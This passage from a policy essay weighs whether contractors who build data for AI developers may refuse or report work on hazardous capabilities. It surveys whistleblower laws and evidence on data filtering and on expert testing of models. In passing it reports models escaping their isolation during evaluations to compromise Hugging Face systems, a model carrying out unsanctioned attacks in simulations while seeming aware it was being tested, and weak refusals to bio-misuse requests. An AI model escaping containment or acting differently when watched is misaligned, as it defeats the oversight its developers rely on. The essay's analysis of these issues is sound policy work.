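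The decision hurt OpenAI commercially. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that it came a day before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Without the test results, OpenAI would have had less reason to accept that harm.

The case is only partly relevant to data workers. The tests concerned the model's behaviour, not a hazardous capability, and NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the concerns to OpenAI's own researchers. The article does not show that contractors' work caused the delay.

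Two other episodes from the same months are closer. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August, after internal evaluations, OpenAI could not rule out that the earlier GPT-6 Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. A model with that rating might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. These evaluations did test for dangerous capabilities, but they were again internal.

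In the other episode, described in the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the outside biosecurity group SecureBio tested a later model before its release in November. SecureBio received access on October 26 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. When OpenAI switched off the separate filters that normally surround the model, an early version rarely refused one set of requests related to biological misuse. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the public was probably not about to receive an unprotected model. But the model's own refusals, a second layer of protection, had been weak, and OpenAI strengthened them because outside experts had been willing to do work that looked alarming.

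The effect of refusing to test a model depends on the developer's release policy. If the developer releases a model only after showing that it is safe, a refusal would delay the release until the developer found new testers. It would cause no delay if the developer releases models unless someone finds a problem. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" standard in August was closer to the first policy, but a company under competitive pressure has an incentive to treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

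Critics of the developers reply that testing can serve as cover for a release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched the model on September 3, less than four weeks after it had caused such concern in August. OpenAI had rated it "critical" and restricted its most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. On September 28, Jackson notes, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that the model, already released, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, so its behaviour in real use might differ.

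The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra was also temporary, in a sense. OpenAI said it would use the same base model for future versions, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after shelving its predecessor. A critic could fairly call the tests quality control for a product that was always going to ship, but quality control is worth having if it removes dangerous faults. Seven weeks is also longer than any delay that data workers are known to have imposed on a frontier model.

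Testing can also help developers make their models more capable. The ability to predict the results of biology experiments is relevant to misuse, but it would also be valuable to OpenAI's scientific customers. If a test of this ability shows a developer where its model is weak, the developer can work on those weaknesses without ever training on the test questions.

Tests can even do direct harm. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during internal cybersecurity evaluations, the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A security researcher who had declined to help because the isolation looked inadequate would have had a good reason.

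Whether a worker should help with a test therefore depends largely on what the developer will do with a bad result. OpenAI says it now requires models to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff can use them, and that jailbreak testing by insiders and outsiders leads to fixes. If so, a worker who refuses to help with these tests removes a real obstacle to unsafe use. Little protection is lost if nobody would have acted on the results. An expert contractor will rarely know whether the developer will act on a test's results, and may guess wrong.

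### Who pays for a refusal

Refusal also puts the financial burden of other people's decisions on the least secure people in the chain. An annotator earning the median pay in the union's American survey would lose about $1,900 if refusing on grounds of conscience meant losing a month's work. Someone else would have designed the product, and the task description on which the annotator based the decision probably would not have explained its purpose.

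Executives can slow the same work directly. NPR reports that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September 2026, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown because companies lacked adequate safeguards for the most capable systems. OpenAI had earlier stopped some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and it held back certain larger training runs for longer. None of these pauses required persuading thousands of contractors to give up their income. If executives agree that the work is moving too fast, it is hard to see why annotators should have to stop it.

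Jackson praised OpenAI for shelving its model but thought it "incredibly worrying" that a private company was making the decision, and argued for rules that would let governments assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. A well-publicised right to refuse could weaken demand for such rules, because officials and executives could point to the workers as a safeguard. If a dangerous model was then released, some of the blame might fall on contractors who had kept working because they had rent to pay.

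Supporters of a right to refuse have a good answer to part of this, which is that a protected right is not a duty. A worker who needed the money could carry on without breaking any rule. The right would only reduce the loss for people who already want to refuse, and who now bear all of it themselves. Fairness to low-paid workers would be a strange reason to make someone choose between doing a task they object to and losing their income. On this view, the burden of refusing is an argument for protecting refusal and against any safety plan that depends on it.

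If contractors may decline a task but earn nothing until the vendor finds them another, the right to refuse is mostly useful to people with savings or a second job. Biologists are probably more likely than annotators to have either. Paying contractors while they are off the project, or moving them to other work at the same rate, would make the right more equally useful.

But better protection would also make the selection problem worse. Some worried people stay on a project because they would be penalized for refusing, and they may do some good there. Without the penalty, more of them will leave. A vendor could limit the loss by moving objectors to safeguard work, where their caution would be useful, unless safeguard work is what they object to.

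## The case for reporting instead, and what the law protects

A third view is that data workers who are worried about hazardous capabilities should tell someone who can intervene, and that the law should protect them when they do. Reporting gives regulators and the public information they often cannot get any other way, whereas a vendor can usually replace the labour of a worker who refuses. A biologist who reports a worrying project can also keep working on it, so the project retains a careful person, the developer still gets its safety tests, and the biologist still gets paid.

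### One report among forty workers

Suppose 500 specialists are qualified for a project that needs 40. The project would be short of staff only if at least 461 of them (92%) refused to work on it. Reporting needs far less agreement. If each of the 40 people hired has an independent 5% chance of reporting the project, the chance of at least one report is about 87% (1 − 0.95^40). Even if each person's chance is only 2%, the chance of at least one report is about 55%.

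The weak point is the assumption that the workers' reports are independent. All 40 workers read the same task description, and if it hides the purpose of the work, none of them has anything to report. Suppose that in half of such projects nobody can see the hazard, and in the other half each worker has a 10% chance of reporting it. The average worker still has a 5% chance of reporting, but the chance of at least one report falls to 49%. The workers also share a vendor and a confidentiality agreement, so whatever keeps one of them from reporting will probably keep others from reporting too.

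People may also keep quiet because they expect someone else to speak. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled this in 1985 as the "volunteer's dilemma". Each of *n* people gains *b* if at least one of them acts, and anyone who acts loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*. Someone who acts therefore gets *b* − *c* for certain, while someone who waits gets *b* unless all the others wait too. If everyone reasons the same way, each acts with the probability that makes acting and waiting equally attractive, and the chance that nobody acts is (*c*/*b*) raised to the power *n*/(*n* − 1).

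In the model, if reporting harms the worker who does it half as much as a report benefits each worker, two workers produce at least one report 75% of the time, but 40 workers do so only 51% of the time. More witnesses make a report less likely because each relies more on the rest. If the harm is only a fifth of the benefit, the figure for 40 workers rises to 81%. Real workers differ more than the model assumes, and a few will report whatever the consequences. Still, the model gives a good reason to care about legal protection, since retaliation is probably most of the harm from reporting.

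A report also has to reach someone who can act on it. SecureBio's warning about weak refusals worked because it went to OpenAI, which could change the model. A state official who receives a contractor's account of odd biology questions may have no power over the developer and no colleague who can judge the questions. If officials act on one sound report in ten, an 87% chance of a report means about a 9% chance of a response.

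Officials would also have to separate sound reports from mistaken ones. Suppose one project in a hundred is hazardous, and each worker on a harmless project has a 1% chance of reporting it by mistake. A third of the harmless projects would then produce a report, and officials would hear about roughly 38 harmless projects for every hazardous one. Mistaken refusals are arguably worse, since they take labour away from useful work, while a mistaken report mostly takes up an official's time. But officials who received mostly false alarms might soon stop reading reports carefully.

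Reporting can also be slow. The developer may receive a project's exercises and train on them before anyone has read the complaint. A contractor who doesn't want to contribute in the meantime needs protection for refusing as well as for reporting.

### Confidentiality agreements

A confidentiality agreement like Mercor's covers most of what a data worker could usefully report. A contractor who breaks it risks removal from the project, a claim for damages, or a court order to stop talking. The vendor might never sue, and a court might not enforce the agreement against someone who had warned of a real danger, but a person earning a few hundred dollars a week from the work can't afford to risk a lawsuit.

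American law limits these agreements a little. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person is not liable for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity applies to contractors as well as employees. It does not stop a vendor from dropping the contractor afterwards, and it is little use to someone who wants to report something dangerous but legal.

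Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind raised the same problem in June 2024 in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Weeks earlier, the press had revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would release former staff from those terms. The letter argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have only weak obligations to share it, so employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. Ordinary whistleblower law did not protect them enough, because it focuses on illegal conduct and many AI risks were not yet regulated.

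The signatories asked companies for four commitments:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- to support a culture of open criticism;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI responded that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, which suggests how safe they felt.

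The letter is about employees. A contractor has usually signed with a vendor, so a developer's promise not to enforce its own agreements would leave the contractor's agreement in force. To protect contractors, the developer would also have to require its vendors to make the same promise.

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell a report from a breach of confidence. The Associated Press ("OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks", October 2026) reported that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being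 told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell whose account is right without seeing the messages. A company needs some rules about sensitive information, including information about hazardous capabilities, but it can also use those rules to remove people it finds inconvenient. The effect on other workers may be much the same in either case. An expert contractor who reads that OpenAI dismissed three of its own safety researchers in a dispute about sensitive information will probably conclude that a contractor would fare no better.

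### What the main laws and bills cover

The statutes differ in whom they protect, and protection for reporting is much more common than protection for refusing. The table covers the case of an independent contractor who works for a data vendor.

| Law or bill | Status | If the contractor reports | If the contractor refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Not covered, unless legally an employee | Not covered, unless legally an employee and the task is unlawful |
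| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill in Congress | Covered against the vendor | Not covered |
| Current law on federal contractors | In force | Mainly covers contractors' employees | Not covered |
| Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act | Passed by the Senate in May 2026; amended version before the House in late November | Possibly covered, on federal work | Possibly covered, on federal work, if the order is unlawful |
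| EU Whistleblower Directive with the AI Act | In force | Covered for breaches of EU law | Not covered |
| National Labor Relations Act | In force | Not covered | Not covered |

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The largest must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, and all must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, explains how these duties extend whistleblower protection. California already protected employees who reported illegal conduct, and it is now illegal for a developer to ignore its own safety plan or mislead the public about catastrophic risks. An employee who reports either violation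 to the authorities is therefore protected.

The act also protects reports of dangers that break no law, but only if they come from "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks courts could read this definition to include much of a developer's staff or only part of its safety team. An engineer who noticed a danger while working on something else might have no protection for reporting it.

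The act does not cover contractors. Earlier drafts did, but legislators removed them. LawAI considers this a particularly serious gap because developers often rely on contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations. Staff of outside evaluation organisations also get no protection, whether they make a report or help with a government investigation.

Contractors could try to get around the exclusion by arguing that they are really employees. LawAI suggests this might work for people who work full-time for a single company on long contracts. California's labour code also presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hiring company can show, among other things, that the work falls outside its usual business. That would be hard to show for a vendor whose usual business is selling experts' work to AI developers, though the code has many exemptions for professionals. Contractors who won the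 argument would probably count as the vendor's employees, not the developer's. California's general whistleblower law would then protect them for reporting illegal conduct or refusing to take part in it. But they would have to win in court first, probably after losing the work.

The act's definition of catastrophic risk would exclude many hazards that data workers might see. It covers only models that could materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. If a red-teamer found that a model would help a person plan an attack on a power grid, that would not count as a catastrophic risk,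 because a human would be directing the attack. New York's whistleblower law, by contrast, covers a serious danger to even one person.

It is also unclear what would follow from a report. Whistleblowers can go to the state attorney general, who has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law. Companies send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which lacks clear power to make a developer change anything. The fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53, although a whistleblower can also sue for damages.

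The act is better on internal reporting. Large developers must run an anonymous channel for concerns about catastrophic risks, send monthly updates to the person who raised a concern, and brief the board on these reports quarterly. A developer could open the channel to its vendors' contractors at very little cost, but the act doesn't require this.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would go considerably further for contractors by expressly covering current and former independent contractors. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with co-sponsors from both parties. The bill defines an employer as anyone who pays a person for work, which for a biologist on Mercor's platform is Mercor. Mercor could not remove, threaten or blacklist the biologist for lawfully reporting a violation of federal law or a failure to "appropriately respond"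 to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

The report could go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, or someone at the employer with the right authority. A contractor who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the secretary had not decided within 180 days. The remedies include reinstatement, twice the lost pay with interest, and legal costs. The vendor could not use a contract to remove these rights or require arbitration first.

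These remedies suit a salaried employee better than a contractor whose hours change every week. Mercor's figures in May imply average pay of about $470 a week, so double back pay for ten weeks without work would be $9,400. The vendor could argue that it owed nothing because it had never promised any hours. Recovering legal costs may matter more to a contractor than the back pay, because few lawyers would otherwise take so small a case.

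Proving retaliation would be hard too. The worker has to show that the report contributed to the vendor's decision, and vendors often pause projects and remove people for other reasons. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) wrote *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies. The paper proposes that courts presume retaliation when an employer takes action against someone within 90 days of a report. If a vendor cut a contractor's hours to zero one week after a complaint, it would then have to prove it had another reason.

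Gitau and colleagues support the bill and think it already meets most standards of good practice. Their strongest criticism is of the words "failure to appropriately respond", which would require a whistleblower to show both that the danger existed and that the company had dealt with it badly. They find no comparable statute that requires both. A company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, however superficial. Meeting this requirement would be even harder for a vendor's contractor, who may see a dangerous answer on the screen but has no way of knowing what the developer did about it. Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase, so that reporting the danger itself would be enough.

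They also note that the bill would not clearly protect a researcher at an evaluation organisation against the AI developer whose model the researcher tests, because the researcher's contract is with the organisation and the developer may not be paying at all. The same applies to data workers. A developer that pays Mercor rather than the biologist may not be the biologist's employer under the bill, even though it can end the project. The bill protects internal reports only if they go to someone at the employer, so a contractor who wrote to the developer's safety team might be less protected than one who wrote to Congress, although the safety team could probably fix the problem sooner. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, and to any company that can influence such a person's work through a contract.

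Several of their other proposals would make it harder to silence people. One would forbid employers from using confidentiality agreements to discourage protected reports. The bill as written only makes such agreements unenforceable against a worker who has made a report, so a vendor could still ask contractors to sign broad, frightening ones. Another would fine organisations up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for each violation. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, the maximum would be $50 million, which is 5,000 times California's. A third would protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is serious and imminent.

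The bill does not protect people who refuse an instruction, and Gitau and colleagues propose an amendment that would. It would bar employers from punishing a person for disobeying an instruction that the person reasonably believed would violate federal law or a state law on AI. Federal employees already have a similar right.

This is narrower than the right to refuse that campaigners want. Writing a dual-use biology exercise is legal, and so is almost everything else that data workers do for AI developers. A contractor who declined because the finished model might help an attacker would not be disobeying an unlawful instruction, so the amendment would not apply. The amendment could make an important difference if a developer's published safety plan said that it would not do a certain kind of work without particular safeguards. SB 53 might then make it unlawful to go ahead without them, and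 a worker could refuse to take part. The more specific developers' published commitments are, the more refusals such a rule would protect, though developers might respond by making their commitments vaguer.

The bill had not become law when Gitau and colleagues published their analysis in July 2026, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Even if it passes, it would probably do little for annotators in Kenya, because American courts generally presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise, and the bill does not mention workers abroad.

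### Work on federal contracts

Another bill, which isn't about AI, has come closer to passing and would protect some refusals. Current law protects employees of federal contractors and subcontractors, along with people who provide personal services to the government under contract. According to the US Small Business Administration's page *Whistleblower Protection Laws*, employers may not punish them for reporting what they reasonably believe to be lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, gross waste or abuse of authority on a federal contract. The law does not protect them for refusing an illegal order. *Senate Report 118-202*, on an earlier version of the bill, identified this as one of the differences between contractors' employees and other workers that the legislation was meant to remove.

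The U.S. House of Representatives' *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026), in the version prepared for a House vote in July, would forbid reprisals against a person for refusing an order that would break a law, rule or regulation related to a federal contract or grant. It would also protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and employers could not use private agreements to waive these rights. It would cover contractors and subcontractors themselves, as well as their employees.

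This last change could extend the law to some expert contractors. If a federal agency paid a developer to build a model, and the developer paid a vendor for biologists to test it, a self-employed biologist might count as a subcontractor. A biologist writing exercises for the developer's general commercial model probably would not, even if the government later bought access to it. Contractors often don't know which client they are working for, so many would not know whether the law applied to them.

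The bill has had little open opposition. The Senate introduced its version, S. 4631, on May 21 and passed it the same day by unanimous consent (Congress Docket, *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026*, 2026). The House passed its own version by voice vote on July 20 (House Oversight Democrats, *Ranking Member Robert Garcia and Chairman James Comer Pass Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). Both chambers have to pass a bill in the same form, so the House then took up S. 4631.

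The House debated the bill on November 30. Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026) reports that supporters won the voice vote. Representative Grothman, who had moved the bill and spoken for it, then objected that too few members were present, which postponed the decision. Members often make this objection to get a recorded vote, so it does not necessarily mean that Grothman had changed sides. The House scheduled the vote for December 1, according to Newsroom America's *House Returns Tuesday to Take Up Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026). That article lists the bill "as amended", so the Senate would have to approve the House's changes before the bill could become law.

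### The European Union

European law gives the most protection to contractors who report. The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers people who learn of a breach of EU law through their work, including self-employed people and anyone working under the supervision of a company's contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. This description fits the data-vendor chain quite well. The directive forbids retaliation, including cancelling a contract for services early. People who report properly are not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. They can also go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public.

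The EU's AI Act applies the directive to breaches of the act, with full protection due from August 2026. The act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which can include help with weapons of mass destruction. A contractor who believed a developer had ignored such a risk could therefore report a possible breach of law, much as a California employee can under SB 53. A contractor whose only concern was that a properly managed project might still turn out badly would have no breach to report under the directive.

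The directive protects reporting and does not mention refusal. Its reach is also uncertain, because member states enforce it through their own laws and courts. A biologist in Berlin who loses a contract with a German vendor can clearly turn to the German courts. A biologist in Nairobi who works for an American vendor can report a breach to European authorities, but would struggle to get a European court to order the vendor to take them back.

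### Refusing together under US labour law

American employees who stop work together have a protection that individual objectors lack. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act jointly for "mutual aid or protection", even without a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court upheld an order to reinstate seven workers whose employer had fired them for walking out of a freezing machine shop. The act expressly excludes independent contractors, so a vendor may stop giving work to contractors who walk out together.

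Even an employee might not be protected for refusing work because of a product's effects, since a model's possible use in an attack on strangers is not a working condition, unlike the freezing workshop. The Supreme Court has accepted that employees can act together on matters beyond their own workplace if those matters are closely enough connected to their interests as employees. Workers who objected both to a dangerous project and to the disturbing material they were exposed to while working on it would have a stronger claim than workers who objected only to the danger.

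Contractors who refuse work jointly may also face liability under competition law, which treats them as separate businesses. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that a group of private lawyers in Washington, DC, had illegally fixed prices by agreeing to stop taking court-appointed criminal cases until the city raised their fees. The boycott was illegal even though higher fees might have given poor defendants better lawyers. A joint refusal purely on grounds of conscience would be easier to defend, because the refusers would not be seeking more money for themselves, as the lawyers were, and the Court has protected boycotts with political aims. But if biologists refused a project together until the vendor agreed to pay objectors for their lost hours, they would be making a demand about pay, and their attorneys would have to explain how it differed from the 1990 boycott.

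## Do developers need these workers to create or find hazardous capabilities?

Legal protection would make it safer for a data worker to refuse, but a refusal slows a developer only if the developer needs that worker. That need depends on how the model gains a hazardous capability. A model can gain one from general training on public text and code, where paid specialists matter very little. The developer can also add targeted expert data and graded exercises in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. Specialists do affect the results of this targeted training, but the size of their effect is hard to measure. After training, people can draw more out of the model, which is called elicitation. This work depends on specialists the most, although it often takes only a handful of people.

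### What models learn from public text

Developers first train a language model on an enormous collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. The biology in that collection comes mainly from textbooks, papers and websites, and the people who wrote them can't withdraw it. Researchers test how much a model's abilities depend on particular documents by training a new model without them.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). One was trained on the full collection of 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. For others, filters removed documents about dual-use biology, and the strictest filtering removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The team tested all the models on harmless questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge about biological threats. In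 the harder version of the test, where models could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

The unfiltered model had therefore learned this material from documents that nobody wrote for an AI developer. Biologists could not have prevented this by refusing to write exercises, because the model learned the material without any.

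Filtering also seems to have a larger effect as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents instead brought that fraction to about one 30th.

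Someone who has the model and the missing data can put back what a developer filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted such attacks, which used up to 305 million tokens of relevant text, much better than models with protections added after training. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues calculate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that an attack of that size would cost less than $100 in computing time for someone who already had suitable text.

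They found a similar result with models trained on protein sequences. Increasing the size of an unfiltered model from 8 million to 3 billion parameters improved its predictions about mutations in viral proteins by 0.196 on a correlation scale, where 1 would be perfect agreement with laboratory results. A model trained without viral proteins gained only 0.071, though it improved as much as the unfiltered model on other proteins. Further training on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for at most about $80. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) made medical knowledge harder to restore by actively suppressing it during pretraining. An attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore it in their billion-parameter model as in a model that had only been trained on filtered data.

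Data is the scarce input in all of these experiments. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black estimate that AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, cost about $1 million to train, but the Protein Data Bank, the public archive it learned from, cost about $12 billion and took decades of laboratory work. They think experimental data may be a strong bottleneck for harmful biological models too, though they are quite uncertain. If they are right, scientists deciding whether to publish a new dataset have more influence over this route than any contractor.

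The language models in these experiments were small by current standards, and the tests mostly measured factual knowledge, which is very different from guiding someone through an experiment. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could also answer questions when given the relevant passage, so a model with a search tool might not need to have memorised it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that filtering the huge datasets behind general-purpose models is expensive and error-prone, and can lower the quality of the data.

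Specialists help build the filters. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs partly on documents that experts had labelled, but a language model drew up the list of suspicious keywords and labelled the general text. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor filter can work well if the developer uses enough computing power and accepts losing more harmless text. If biologists refused to label such documents, it would be an inconvenience, but the developer's decision about whether to filter matters far more.

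### What paid experts add in training

Paid experts can show a model how to use what it has read. Around early 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI had paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer difficult questions that took about two hours each. For one question, biologists had to compare laboratory methods for studying many genetic variants at once and recommend one for a budget under $50,000. A model could find each method in the literature, but choosing between them on a limited budget takes judgment that scientists rarely write down.

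At $200 an answer, one answer from each of the 300 people would have cost $60,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But experts could never write as much text as pretraining uses. If a typical answer ran to 1,000 tokens, the 305 million tokens in the *Deep Ignorance* attacks would take 305,000 answers and cost $61 million. The value of expert data must lie in its quality or in the grading that comes with it.

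Rathi and Radford think that a model gets its capabilities from pretraining and that later training only makes them usable. This may understate the effect of graded exercises, since a model that attempts a hard problem thousands of times can learn to combine facts in ways that no document spells out. No public study appears to have compared two otherwise identical models, one trained with expert-written exercises in a hazardous field and one without. Outsiders therefore cannot say how much capability a developer would lose if experts stopped writing these exercises. The loss would probably affect planning and troubleshooting more than factual knowledge, but a policy should not rest on my reading of the evidence.

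Cybersecurity experts are easier to do without at this stage because a computer can check much of the work. For example, it can test whether an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw, works. Some of the problems are also available for free, since researchers publish newly discovered flaws so that people can fix them. OpenAI built one test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, all disclosed between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Developers can also turn published flaws like these into training exercises.

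Specialists still do some of the hardest testing. Experts led OpenAI's assessments of Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system, and the security firm Irregular tested the model on 226 challenges involving real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If outside security experts refused to write exercises, a developer could still use published flaws, automatic marking and its own staff, but it would be more likely to miss weaknesses that its automatic tests do not cover.

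Biology has fewer automatic checks because the answer often depends on what happens in a laboratory. A computer can compare a model's prediction with an existing measurement, but it is much less reliable at judging whether a new design would work. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes an automated test of whether the model can get DNA designs past the screening that synthesis companies use. Anthropic plans to drop this test, partly because the scoring can reject designs that might work and pass others that would not function biologically.

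### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known measure of hazardous knowledge in biology is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety introduced in 2025. PhD-level virologists wrote and reviewed its 322 questions, which cover practical problems in a virology laboratory. Each question describes a situation, sometimes with an image, and offers four to ten statements. Test-takers get credit only if they select every true statement and no false ones. Partly because the marking is strict, the 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%.

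The leading models now score more than twice that. SecureBio measured 52.0% for a version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, higher than any of the experts scored. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54% for that model in June. In September, OpenAI reported 55.78% for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic reported 58% for Mythos 5.1.

The virologists had to do this work only once. Developers have given the same questions to one model after another, and would still have them if every virologist refused to write more. But tests become less useful when models find them too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that two of the four tests OpenAI uses to judge whether a model could help a novice may have become too easy, and that OpenAI is considering retiring them. OpenAI is also retiring two of its three older tests for the more advanced danger of designing something new,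 and has added three others. A developer that lost its experts could manage for a while with old tests, but would then find it increasingly hard to tell whether its models had become more dangerous.

The results also depend on what a test requires. The table compares Astra with experts on three of OpenAI's tests. In the last column, each refusal counts as a correct answer, which gives a cautious upper limit on the model's knowledge.

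| Test | Questions | Expert benchmark | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | 31% (about the 80th percentile) | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Open-ended troubleshooting of published protocols | 108 | 54% (the 80th percentile) | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Unwritten know-how and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 60 | 80% (the experts' most common answers) | 63.33% | 90.00% |

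Astra did worse than good experts at explaining in its own words how to fix a failed experiment. This task is closer than multiple choice to real laboratory work and to what an expert contractor does when grading a model's answer. In the last row, Astra refused so many questions that its score could be above or below the experts' benchmark. Someone has to judge what such a result means, and OpenAI chose, as a precaution, to treat the model as highly capable in biology.

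### What experts notice that scores miss

Specialists who question a model can find things that a fixed test misses. Three SecureBio staff with PhDs and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours questioning versions of GPT-5.5. They found that the model sometimes complied with a risky request when they presented it as harmless. In one exchange, it proposed a set of experiments that largely matched an unpublished follow-up study, a similarity that only someone who knew about the study could have recognised.

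Even at $150 an hour, 22 hours of this work would cost $3,300. A developer could easily afford that, but might struggle to find three other people with the same range of experience if these three declined.

Anthropic's expert red-teamers rated how much Mythos 5.1 would help with a catastrophic attack, on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks) to 4 (rare insights like those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. With so few people on a panel and so much disagreement, losing one or two experts could change what the developer concludes.

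The red-teamers also caught calculations that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model were more likely to spot such errors, while others built on them. If a developer replaced specialists with cheaper, less experienced testers, those testers might rate a plan as dangerous when it would fail, or overlook the one good idea in it.

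### Trials with novices and experts

Another way to measure danger is to give some people access to a model and see whether they do better than people without it. Two 2026 trials with novices produced rather different results.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested people on work done entirely on computers. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience attempted longer tasks. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with access to models were about four times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). Novices with access outscored experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. They also did worse than the models alone, which suggests that the novices sometimes lowered the models' accuracy.

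*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in a real laboratory, the largest of its kind made public. Its 153 novices attempted tasks related to viral genetics. Those given LLMs did about 1.4 times as well as those without, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have made no difference or even lowered performance. The models were from mid-2025, and newer ones might help more.

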